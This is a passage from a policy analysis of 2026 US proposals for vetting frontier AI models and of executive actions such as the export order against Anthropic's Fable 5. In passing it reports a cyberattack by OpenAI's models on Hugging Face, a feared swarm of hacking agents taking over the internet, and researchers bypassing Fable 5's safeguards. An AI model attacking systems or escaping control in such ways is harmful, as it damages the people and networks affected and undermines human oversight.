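| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Any developer of a system above 10^26 operations | Department of Energy | Refusing to take part or to supply information | No order needed, since release is illegal | No clause displacing it |
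| Anthropic's draft | Very large models from developers with high AI revenue or research spending, going by its June framework | Developers and registered evaluators | Imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage, from three listed causes | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Displaces some laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports |
| OpenAI's blueprint | The most capable models | CAISI and outside auditors | Nothing | Nobody | Displaces laws on the same frontier risks |
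| Senate draft | Models with the most advanced abilities | In dispute | A finding that the model is unsafe | The government, subject to challenge in court | Displaces state AI laws, to an unpublished extent |

### A hacking model three weeks from release

Suppose a very large developer finds that its new model can break into well-defended company networks with little human help, and plans to release it in 21 days. Suppose also that the law in question is fully in force.

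The FRONTIER Act does not require a government tester to see the model. The developer assesses it under its own plan and publishes the results by day 21. The licensed auditor has access to the company's records, staff and systems. If the auditor decides on day 1 that its last favourable report no longer holds, it has until day 8 to tell the company and the Commerce Department. The company then has until day 15 to reply, and the auditor has until day 22 to give an opinion on the reply. The company must send both documents to the department by day 29. The model could therefore be on sale for a week before the ordinary process ends.

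The emergency process is quicker. If the auditor decides on day 1 that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary by day 4. The Secretary could suspend the release the next day, for up to 45 days. Anthropic's draft is much the same up to that point, but the department would then have to persuade a judge before the release was suspended.

Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, a developer cannot lawfully release a model unless it gives the Department of Energy whatever the department asks for, perhaps including the weights. The department's own experts then attack the model and may learn far more than a private auditor would. But the bill sets no deadline for the tests. A developer could argue on day 21 that it had taken part and was free to release the model, while the department might reply that taking part means waiting for the result. The developer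 could still release the model even if the result arrived in time and was alarming.

Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would test the model within a time limit set by law. If Congress set that limit at 14 days, a well-staffed centre would report by day 14, the developer would have a week to add safeguards, and the public could read the findings and the company's response. But if the centre were overstretched and missed the deadline, the release would go ahead anyway. The system's quality would therefore depend almost entirely on the centre's budget.

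The FRONTIER Act is the only one of the three that could stop the release because of what the model can do. The other two are better at ensuring that the government examines the model itself. A law that combined compulsory government testing with a time-limited power to halt a release would come close to what Sexton wants, and the Senate bill might do that if Klobuchar gets the testing provisions she wants.

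### Slow lawmaking and ageing thresholds

Congress has failed for years to pass a law on frontier AI, and developers may release several generations of models while it negotiates. Even a law that passed quickly would take a long time to work. If the FRONTIER Act became law on 1 February 2027, the Commerce Department would have until 31 July to write its main regulations. Large developers would have until February 2028 to publish their plans and hire their first auditors. The largest would not need a licensed auditor until a year after the department had licensed one able to take on a client, which could easily be late 2028.

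Bullock's point about practice partly answers this objection, since a process that takes two years to set up should start now. The Secretary could also issue emergency orders from the day the bill became law, but for the first year or two there would be no licensed auditors to give warning. Voluntary testing would still have to fill that gap, so a statute of this kind is no reason to abandon the agreements with CAISI.

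A law can also go out of date. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a policy institute, thinks the FRONTIER Act avoids this because it licenses auditors "instead of baking detailed technical standards into law". Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, which promotes independent verification, expects competing auditors to improve their methods faster than Congress could. The Act's text partly supports them, since each auditor must explain how its methods will keep pace with the technology and loses its licence if they become obsolete.

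This addresses how auditors examine a model, but not which models they examine. The bill sets a threshold for the number of computing operations used in training, which the Under Secretary can only raise. The revenue and spending thresholds can also only go up. Yet the bill requires the Under Secretary to consider improvements in training efficiency, which would usually be a reason to lower the computing threshold. If developers learned to train equally dangerous models with half the computing power, a model that now takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations would take 6 × 10^25 and fall outside the bill, including its emergency orders.

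The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has a similar weakness. The Department of Energy can propose a new definition of an advanced system, but adopting it is no easier than amending the law, because the change takes effect only after Congress passes a joint resolution and the president signs it or Congress overrides a veto.

The sponsors have a reason for the one-way rule, since small developers would worry about an official who could bring them under the Act at any time. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, praised the FRONTIER Act in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte for covering only "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models. Congress could address small developers' concern by allowing a lower threshold only for models that match the tested abilities of those already covered. After *Loper Bright*, it would have to grant that discretion explicitly.

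### Whether the bar for a halt is too high

Sexton's main complaint about the FRONTIER Act is that it doesn't require anyone to decide whether a model is safe before its public release. The Secretary may intervene only when a catastrophe is imminent, and by then it could be too late. Once a developer has published a model's weights, for instance, an order to stop distributing them does little about the copies people already have.

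The bill sets a lower bar than the word "imminent" suggests, because it defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. The disaster itself doesn't have to be close. The coming release would only have to create a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster on the required scale, and the Secretary wouldn't need to identify a hacker with a target and a date. This condition is easier to meet than the one in Ball and Frazier's proposal, under which CISA would need a "specific significant incident" before it could spend emergency money.

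The required scale is the bigger obstacle. The deaths or damage must come from a single incident, so a model that helped thousands of criminals steal $200,000 each from small businesses could cause more than $1 billion of damage in total without meeting the definition. Baker Botts observed that no incident disclosed by the leading laboratories so far has caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. One of their models could still have posed such a risk, but a Secretary would have no past disaster to cite.

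Defenders of a high bar can reply that a lower one would give the Secretary great power over a few companies. An official who could stop any model with a worrying test score could use that power against a developer that had annoyed the White House, a risk Sexton admits. A high bar for stopping a model seems reasonable if the government has a good chance of seeing the danger in time. The weaker part of the FRONTIER Act is that it requires no government test, so the Secretary depends on a private auditor to report the danger.

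### The price in state law

Most of these proposals would preempt state laws on frontier AI, several of which are in force or due to take effect. Developers want one set of rules, and Republicans such as Obernolte have made preemption a condition of their support. A testing law can be written without preemption, as the Hawley-Blumenthal bill is, but that bill has not advanced since its introduction.

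The dispute was fiercest over the June draft, which would have blocked for three years any state law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. Some commentators thought this would affect only a few state laws on catastrophic risk. Bullock would have welcomed that as a fair exchange, but he doubted that courts would read the phrase so narrowly, because no earlier federal law uses it and judges tend to consider what a state law does as well as what it is called. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do.

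By the same reasoning, a state rule about chatbots for children could count as regulating development if a company could obey it only by training its model differently. Bullock listed laws in Texas, California and Colorado that the draft would almost certainly have displaced. Losing the laws that states had not yet written would have mattered more. States have passed AI laws much more easily than Congress has, so a three-year ban might have left the country with whatever Congress agreed on in 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) also reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

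Out of Control's *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a reply to Bullock, called it strange to leave the national framework to the states. It saw more room than ever for a deal in Congress, but warned that a deal is harder to reach when people disagree about what is on offer. That is a fair point about the negotiations, but the disagreement also counts against the bill's drafting, since lawyers who dispute its meaning before it passes will keep disputing it in court.

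The FRONTIER Act is much narrower. It blocks state rules for AI developers on three subjects: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of those risks, and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets. States keep their general laws, their rules for companies that only use AI, and their laws protecting children. A state attorney general can also choose to receive developers' reports and sue the developers under the federal act. This is close to the exchange Bullock called reasonable.

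Three problems remain in the text. The preemption has no end date, so if the federal rules proved weak, states could not replace them until Congress acted. It would also start at once, while large developers would have up to a year to publish their plans or undergo an audit. And it protects every AI developer, although the federal duties apply only to those above 10^26 operations. A company with a smaller but dangerous model for designing viruses would not have to report to the federal government under the act, and no state could require a report either. Congress could solve the last two problems by limiting the preemption to developers who already have a federal duty on the same subject.

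Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep their full authority "absent a strong federal law", but its own draft would override some state laws. The two positions are consistent only if the draft counts as strong, and Bullock considers it weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

### Where the bills stand on 5 December 2026

None of these proposals has become law. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its science committee the day it was introduced, and the history in LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows no later step. Trahan has been reworking the bill, so the next version may differ from the July text on any of the points above. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, have an outline for another bill. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025. A member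 of Congress would have to introduce Anthropic's draft or OpenAI's blueprint before Congress could consider it as a bill.

The Senate negotiators seemed closest to a law in September, when Semafor reported that theirs was the only bill with a chance before 2027 and that they might introduce it within a week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a split over how far the bill should go. The negotiators do not appear to have introduced it since.

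Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire and have to be reintroduced. Thune and Cruz will then lose control of the Senate's schedule to the Democrats. House Democrats have prepared for a select committee on AI with subpoena power, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Such a committee could make developers hand over test results and explain them in public, which would give Congress some of the information these bills are meant to produce and would not require the president's signature.

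## The case against compulsory vetting and audits

Some critics of the bills in Congress would oppose compulsory review even if a statute clearly authorised it. Many start from permissionless innovation, a principle whose best-known advocate is Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market policy group. The institute's *Weekend Interview* with Thierer describes the principle as the idea that "society thrives when innovators don't need prior approval to create". In testimony to a House subcommittee, Thierer (2025) contrasted America's "try-first" approach to technology with Europe's "regulate-first" approach, which he blamed for devastating the European digital economy.

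Permissionless innovation puts the burden of proof on officials, so a developer may release a model unless they can show that it breaks a law or does harm. Under a system like the one for new drugs, the developer must first show that the model is safe enough. When nobody knows how dangerous a new model is, neither side can usually prove its case, so the model would be released under the first system and held back under the second.

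### Trump's reasons in September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower AI development. He cited a July cyberattack by OpenAI's models on another AI company, Hugging Face, and worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of such agents could take over the internet. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI broadly agreed with him.

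In Ireland, Trump accepted that AI needed some regulation but named none, and said he wanted to stay ahead of China because "whoever wins with AI wins", according to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also complained of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China, according to Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026). WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* adds that he called the idea of AI destroying the world a "hoax" and asked when industry leaders had ever sought rules that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

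Trump's allies had an answer to that question. Vice President JD Vance said the companies' requests for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse". According to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called Amodei's proposal "regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that protect established companies from newer rivals. That explanation conflicts with the claim that such rules would bankrupt the leading companies.

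Trump also boasted that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. He was therefore willing to restrain a developer, as long as he could decide when. Most free-market critics of regulation find such discretion more worrying than published rules.

### Leverage over what models say

One argument against compulsory vetting is that it gives officials political leverage over developers. A developer earns nothing from a new model until it can release it, so an official who controls the release can demand concessions. Every later administration inherits that power, whatever the first one intended. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, concludes that a review meant to stop cyberattacks will eventually become a way to influence what models say. One official might ask for safeguards against writing hacking tools, and a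 successor might later ask why the model disagrees with federal policy.

Loesel, who works for the James Madison Institute, a free-market policy institute in Florida, uses China as his main example. In 2022 the Chinese government began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms. In 2023 it required public generative AI services to undergo a security assessment and register before launch. Loesel describes the system as light at first. Regulators then began withholding approval until a model satisfied them on safety and "core socialist values", which turned registration into licensing.

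If a company may not launch until an official accepts its registration, the official can block the product by doing nothing. A law can prevent this by letting the developer go ahead once a deadline passes, as OpenAI's blueprint would. China's ruling party also controlled what people could publish long before it registered any algorithms, and Chinese courts were unlikely to stop it. So while the Chinese case is good evidence that a registry can become a veto, it is weak evidence that one would in the United States.

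Castro (2026) argues in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon would have looked very different if the government could easily have held up all the company's commercial releases.

Drug regulation offers mixed evidence about how often this happens. The Cato Institute's *When FDA Becomes Political, Patients’ Autonomy Suffers* warned that politics might lead the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to restrict the abortion drug mifepristone. But an earlier article in the institute's magazine, *FDA Needs More Accountability, Not More Independence*, called political meddling at the agency "extremely rare", largely because civil service rules protected more than 99.9 per cent of its roughly 17,000 employees. Such rules help less if the White House can replace the person in charge at will, as it did at CAISI in April 2026.

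An auditor who cannot block a release has much less leverage, but the libertarian Cato Institute extends the argument to audits in its analysis of the June draft bill. Government-licensed auditors have reasons to be strict, and developers face large fines for violations, so a cautious developer might train its model to avoid lawful subjects that could alarm an auditor. Cato recommends content-neutral standards that cover only a short list of catastrophic harms. The FRONTIER Act partly does this, since a model that merely offends someone falls well outside its definition of catastrophic risk.

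### Delay and foreign rivals

Opponents also argue that reviewers will be too slow. The public blames the regulator if a dangerous product gets through, but few people notice the benefits they missed while a useful product waited, so officials have a reason to delay. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, published in Out of Control, a newsletter that Thierer writes with Neil Chilson, argues that delaying an AI model could do even more damage than delaying a medicine, because people use a model for so many things.

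The cost to developers depends on how long the review takes. Willison (2026) quotes Dean Ball, who co-wrote the plan for voluntary testing, as saying that laboratories have only a few months after release before competition reduces a model's profits. If that period were six months, a 30-day delay would use up about a sixth of it. The delay might only postpone the profitable period if all competitors faced the same wait, but foreign competitors would not have to wait.

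Castro takes the point about foreign competitors further, arguing that compulsory review would weaken American companies without keeping dangerous abilities away from criminals. Other countries will keep building advanced models, and anyone can download the ones whose weights are public. This argument is strong against holding a model back indefinitely but weaker against a short review, because a hospital can use a few weeks' warning to repair its systems before a similar foreign model appears. If foreign developers were three months behind, a two-week review would leave most of the American lead intact.

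*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that clear rules agreed in advance can be faster in practice than "sporadic, unpredictable enforcement". The June order against Anthropic gives this some support, since it took two models off the market for nearly three weeks even though no licensing law was in place.

Delaying a release can make some risks worse. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology pointed out, in an article reposted by Encode, that many of the most worrying risks come from how companies use models internally. A barrier to release would extend the time when only the company can use or study the model. This supports audits that cover internal use, as the FRONTIER Act's would for the largest companies.

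### What approval of drugs and devices costs and prevents

Much of this debate is about the FDA because Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, suggested in May 2026 that advanced models be released only after they had been "proven safe", like drugs. Critics reply that a drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to develop, while an AI model may be obsolete in 10 to 15 months.

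The comparison exaggerates how long the FDA itself takes, because the 10 to 15 years run from a drug's discovery to its registration and include laboratory work and clinical trials. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the agency's median review time was 26.6 months before a 1992 law let it charge companies fees, and fell to about 9.9 months in the period to 2022, while approvals rose. The figures do not show whether faster reviews missed more dangerous drugs. A ten-month review would still be far too long for most AI models.

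Out of Control's best example of the harm from slow approval is propranolol, a heart drug that the FDA approved in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe. According to the article, experts estimate that delays to this and related drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. But the same caution has also saved people. In 1960 and 1961, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. The estimate of deaths from delay leaves out the harm that caution prevents, so it cannot establish on its own whether an approval system is worth having.

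The power to refuse approval also changes what companies do before they apply. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) explain that drug companies run more tests than they otherwise would because they need the results to get approval, and behave well because they will have other drugs to submit later. Once a drug is on sale, the FDA has less leverage. Companies made 85 commitments to further study drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, and had fulfilled only 26 of them by 2013.

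The best numbers in the critics' favour come from medical devices. The FDA puts the riskiest devices in Class III, which has the strictest review, and the least risky in Class I, where most devices need no review before sale. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) compared device types that the FDA moved to a lower class with types it did not move. According to Fiedler's summary in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, moving from Class III to Class II raised patents by 15 a year from a base of 8, and new devices by 2.3 a year from a base of 0.5.

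Rogers found no overall increase in severe adverse events. Fiedler described the evidence on adverse events after devices moved to Class II as mixed and somewhat noisy. ProMarket's *For the FDA, Fewer Regulations Can Create Safer Products* (2023) reported that hospitalisations linked to those devices rose but deaths did not change. In a 2023 summary, Rogers estimated that keeping about 2,500 device types in Class II might cost up to $55 billion a year in lost benefits, if they would respond to deregulation as the deregulated ones had.

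That is a large assumption even for devices, because the FDA probably relaxed the rules where it expected the least trouble. The study covers established types of device, while the debate over frontier AI is about the newest models. A faulty implant also mainly hurts the patient who has it, whereas an AI model could help a criminal attack people who have never used it.

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that drug-style approval would fit frontier AI as it stands. A drug is the same molecule every time, but users can change what a model does by training it further or connecting it to other software, so it is hard to say which version an approval covers. Drug reviewers usually know which organs to check for damage, while AI testers may not know what to look for. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, concludes that a certificate would offer "at most a false sense of security".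 This is a good reason not to call a tested model safe, but it is a weak argument against testing for known dangers such as hacking.

### The cost to small firms

Lyons also argues that compliance costs protect established companies. Lawyers, tests and auditors cost a start-up nearly as much as they cost a large company with far more revenue. Compulsory review therefore keeps some competitors out, which gives the largest companies a reason to ask for it. Thierer's testimony quotes the same argument from a 2023 interview on *The Ezra Klein Show*, that "paperwork favors the powerful". Rogers's results support this argument, since innovation increased most among smaller, less experienced firms after the FDA relaxed its rules.

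The usual reply is to exempt small firms. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends thresholds that match duties to risk and to what an organisation can afford. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes applying frontier rules to large developers, whichever models they build. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that compliance would cost companies of that size a small fraction of what they spend on development.

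The FRONTIER Act requires yearly audits only of companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. If each audit cost $5 million, three years of audits would come to at most 1.5 per cent of a company's AI spending. The cost objection therefore has little force against the FRONTIER Act, but much more against the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which has no exemption for small companies.

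Thresholds leave some problems unsolved. Lyons worries that companies will make their products more alike to satisfy a licensing scheme, which would reduce competition even among large developers. A threshold also exempts a small company that builds a dangerous model.

### Punishing harm afterwards

Most opponents of compulsory review still want companies to pay for the harm they cause. They argue that fraud, hacking and product liability laws already apply to AI, and that the fear of lawsuits makes companies careful. They also argue that developers know their models better than officials do, so review before release would add cost but little safety. Lyons points out that Anthropic found the danger in Mythos through its own tests and limited the release without a government mandate. Sacks told AI executives in September that they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products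 enabled a truly damaging cyberattack.

Liability works fairly well when harms are common, moderate and easy to trace. Lyons expects lawsuits to show, case by case, which abilities cause injury, so that the industry can improve its standards. But when the harm is a rare catastrophe, the first lawsuit comes only after it has happened. Amodei thought a swarm of hacking agents might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A company can't pay more than it owns, so it has no financial reason to keep a disaster from growing beyond that point.

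The victims may also be people who never agreed to the risk. A developer and its customers share the benefits of an early release, but a criminal could use the model to shut down a hospital's computers and harm its patients. A patient who sued would have to show that the developer was responsible for what the criminal did.

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, accept that overregulation of nuclear power did great harm, but note that almost nobody would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons. They think support for permissionless innovation in AI usually depends on an unstated doubt that AI will become that powerful. They propose that the government avoid strict rules for now while spending heavily on expertise, information and legal powers.

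Governments can also use review and liability together, as they do with medicines. The law would then need to settle whether a company that makes a false safety claim but passes the government's tests is still liable for the damage, a question Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, raised in *Cato’s Londoño* (2026). A statute could provide that passing a test is no defence. Audits might make lawsuits easier to decide, because they leave a record of what the company knew and did.

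### Londoño's case for a confining statute

The June order against Anthropic divided the opponents of regulation. In May, Castro and Loesel had argued for voluntary testing at CAISI, and Lyons had relied on lawsuits and companies' own caution. On 17 July, Londoño (2026) argued in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI* that voluntary testing had become "a licensing system in disguise". He expected companies that refused to take part to face retaliation, and pointed out that the government had not published any standard for companies to meet.

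Londoño still considers drug-style approval "deeply flawed". But the FDA must decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, and its process offers some predictability and congressional oversight. Under a licensing law for AI, officials would have to publish their reasons and hear appeals. Anthropic instead had to negotiate in private. Londoño therefore considers the informal system worse than formal licensing, and wants Congress to create a "statutorily bound regime" that covers only significant risks and limits what regulators can do.

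Others moved in the same direction. Two days after the order, Out of Control's *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* compared it to the FDA suddenly telling everyone to stop drinking milk, and asked Congress for a "balanced statutory framework" run by civilians. Ball, in Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), wrote that nobody, including the administration, knew what was required to get a model approved. His colleague King supports the FRONTIER Act's licensed auditors.

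In a June analysis for the Cato Institute, Londoño had already written that light regulation can help innovation if it replaces officials' unpredictable discretion. He worried that companies might capture the system for licensing auditors, but thought private auditors could stop a government from inventing safety problems to punish a company it disliked.

His argument works only if the statute replaces that discretion. If Congress created a formal review but left the president's other powers alone, a developer could pass the review and still receive an export-control order the next day. The FRONTIER Act's clause on catastrophic risk would only partly fix this. Trump is unlikely to sign a bill removing powers he has boasted of using, so supporters might do better to attach the limits to a spending package, as Senator Markey tried to do in response to the order against state AI laws.

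## How executive power was used on AI models in 2026

Supporters of executive action value discretion because it lets officials respond to a new danger within hours. Londoño and other critics fear that it also lets officials act without giving reasons and target companies they dislike. Both sides can find evidence in the events of 2026, when the Commerce Department issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models, the administration asked OpenAI to hold back one of its models from general release, and the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in a dispute over military uses of its models.

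### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive security work. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

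At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter, a notice telling a single company that specified exports now need a licence. The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required a licence to export either model to any country or transfer it to any foreign national, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations.

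The order, meant to keep American technology from China's military, took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Axios reported that automated work stopped partway through and that companies hurried to replace the models, in some cases with cheaper Chinese ones.

Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The source was a report by Amazon researchers. Over the next few days, Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

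On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, "certain trusted partners" and those partners' foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, although it had fewer safeguards, because its users were a small set of known organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed offline. By 27 June other agencies had decided it was safe, but the Pentagon and the National Security Agency had not yet agreed. Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

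By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The filter also blocks more coding requests that are harmless. The company promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help with the testing, and computing power for joint research. Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", but Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded them. Other developers therefore could not learn from the case how to avoid the same restrictions.

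### The government's reasons

The government had a respectable case for acting fast. Anthropic thought the underlying model was too dangerous to release without strong safeguards, and researchers at a major technology company had now got past them. If the problem had been as bad as officials feared, discussing it for longer would have given foreign hackers more time with the model. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official also said Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to officials' concerns had damaged the government's trust in the company.

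In an article on Mondaq, lawyers at Mayer Brown doubted the letter's legal basis but thought public reports of the models' hacking abilities gave the government grounds to worry about foreign military intelligence.

Later evidence makes the danger look smaller. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also reproduce the single demonstration attack in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it also wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Inventing that claim would be risky, because Anthropic has to work with CAISI, which is a government office.

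Officials could reply that a bypass of the safeguards might have exposed more than Amazon found. That possibility would justify switching the model off while testers checked, but it is a weaker reason for keeping it off after most of the agencies involved were satisfied.

Government and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but three days after it, a single outside report undid whatever approval this voluntary testing had given Anthropic. Officials should be able to act on new evidence, but no public standard defined how serious a flaw had to be to justify action. Anthropic argued that every developer's safeguards have flaws of this kind. If so, the government could have withdrawn almost any leading model on the same grounds.

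### The two legal grounds

Lutnick cited two powers. One comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows "interim controls" on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used that power before. The other comes from the department's export regulations, which let its Bureau of Industry and Security require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia.

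The rule on military intelligence does not fit a worldwide order, under which a Canadian programmer and a British bank needed a licence just as a Russian spy agency did. Mayer Brown's lawyers knew of no precedent for using the rule this way. The risk that a spy could open an account under a Canadian name would justify identity checks, but Lutnick gave Anthropic no time to set them up.

The power over emerging technologies isn't limited to a list of countries, so it suits a worldwide order better. But the government still has to show that somebody is exporting a technology. If a programmer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to repair some code, the model runs in a data centre and only text is sent back to her. She never receives the model's weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* accepts that giving a foreigner the weights would probably count as releasing technology,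 but calls it a "considerable stretch" to say the same of the model's answers.

The bureau's record supports that view. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, it advised companies that using software remotely is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. In 2016 it added that potential access to a technology is not a release. Congress is considering a Remote Access Security Act to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers think it lacks that power.

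The rules on "deemed exports" raise a further problem for the government. They treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, which is how the letter could cover a French engineer in San Francisco. But the rules exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the readable source code from it. It would be odd if the French engineer could lawfully receive a whole program as object code but not type questions into one.

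The government's best reply concerns distillation, in which a developer asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek copy its models' abilities this way. Harvard Law Review argues that the comparison with object code answers this argument too. That seems to dismiss the concern a little too quickly, because distillation is a practical way to copy abilities and the companies themselves treat it as a serious threat. But because distillation takes so many questions, it would justify limits on bulk use much better than a ban on every foreign customer.

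Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested another theory, that a single answer from a model could be controlled technology if it contains information needed to build a controlled item. That might support a rule about dangerous outputs, but Lutnick's letter covered the models themselves. The Treasury already uses sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to stop companies from providing certain cloud services to Russia. The tariff ruling of February 2026 left the act's power over exports intact, but according to Harvard Law Review, the act is a weaker basis than export law because it exempts "informational materials", which may include a model's answers.

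The Commerce Department would probably have struggled to defend the order as written. A judge would have had to decide most of the issues without deferring to the department, and the department would have had to explain away its own published opinions.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion, an American company that makes software for litigators, sued the US government on 23 June over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models. It filed the suit in the federal court in Washington, D.C. Legion had built its product around Fable 5, and some of its programmers are Canadians working in Canada. The company called the harm from the curbs "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

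Legion argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and other law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion also claimed that no existing export classification covers access to a model in the cloud, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, asked what would stop the government from doing the same to a company such as OpenAI.

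A week later the government withdrew the order. Legion then voluntarily dropped its claims, according to *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 7 July 2026). No judge had ruled on whether the order was lawful, so the Commerce Department could send a similar letter to another developer.

Anthropic had the most at stake and chose to negotiate. Its spokesperson said it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter quickly. A developer in that position has little to gain from a lawsuit, because a court may take months, while the officials it would be suing can restore its product within a week and will also review its next model. A right of appeal is therefore much less useful to a developer when the restriction is short, even if the restriction is very damaging.

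### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic. Instead, it gave the model only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. The company said it had shown officials the model's abilities beforehand and was limiting the launch at their request. On 8 July the administration gave its "green light" for a broad launch, and OpenAI released the model to everyone the next day.

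This went much better than the order against Anthropic. Nobody lost a tool they already depended on, some partners had early access to the model, and the delay lasted only 13 days. Supporters of voluntary testing can fairly cite it as an example of their system working before the administration had finished its framework.

OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step and wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, including people who defend networks. Officials published neither their reasons for asking nor the test the model eventually passed. The government had legally only made a request, so there was no order to appeal. OpenAI could have refused, but the industry had just seen Anthropic's newest models become unavailable overnight.

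Officials also treated OpenAI more gently than Anthropic, which they had threatened with criminal penalties. The reasons may have been innocent, since Fable 5 was already in public use when officials heard about the problem and GPT-5.6 was not, and officials may have learned from the earlier disruption. But the difference may also have been due to the administration's fight with Anthropic, which had been going on since February.

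### The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic

The dispute was over how the Pentagon could use Claude, Anthropic's main family of models. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, because it thought Claude was not safe enough for either.

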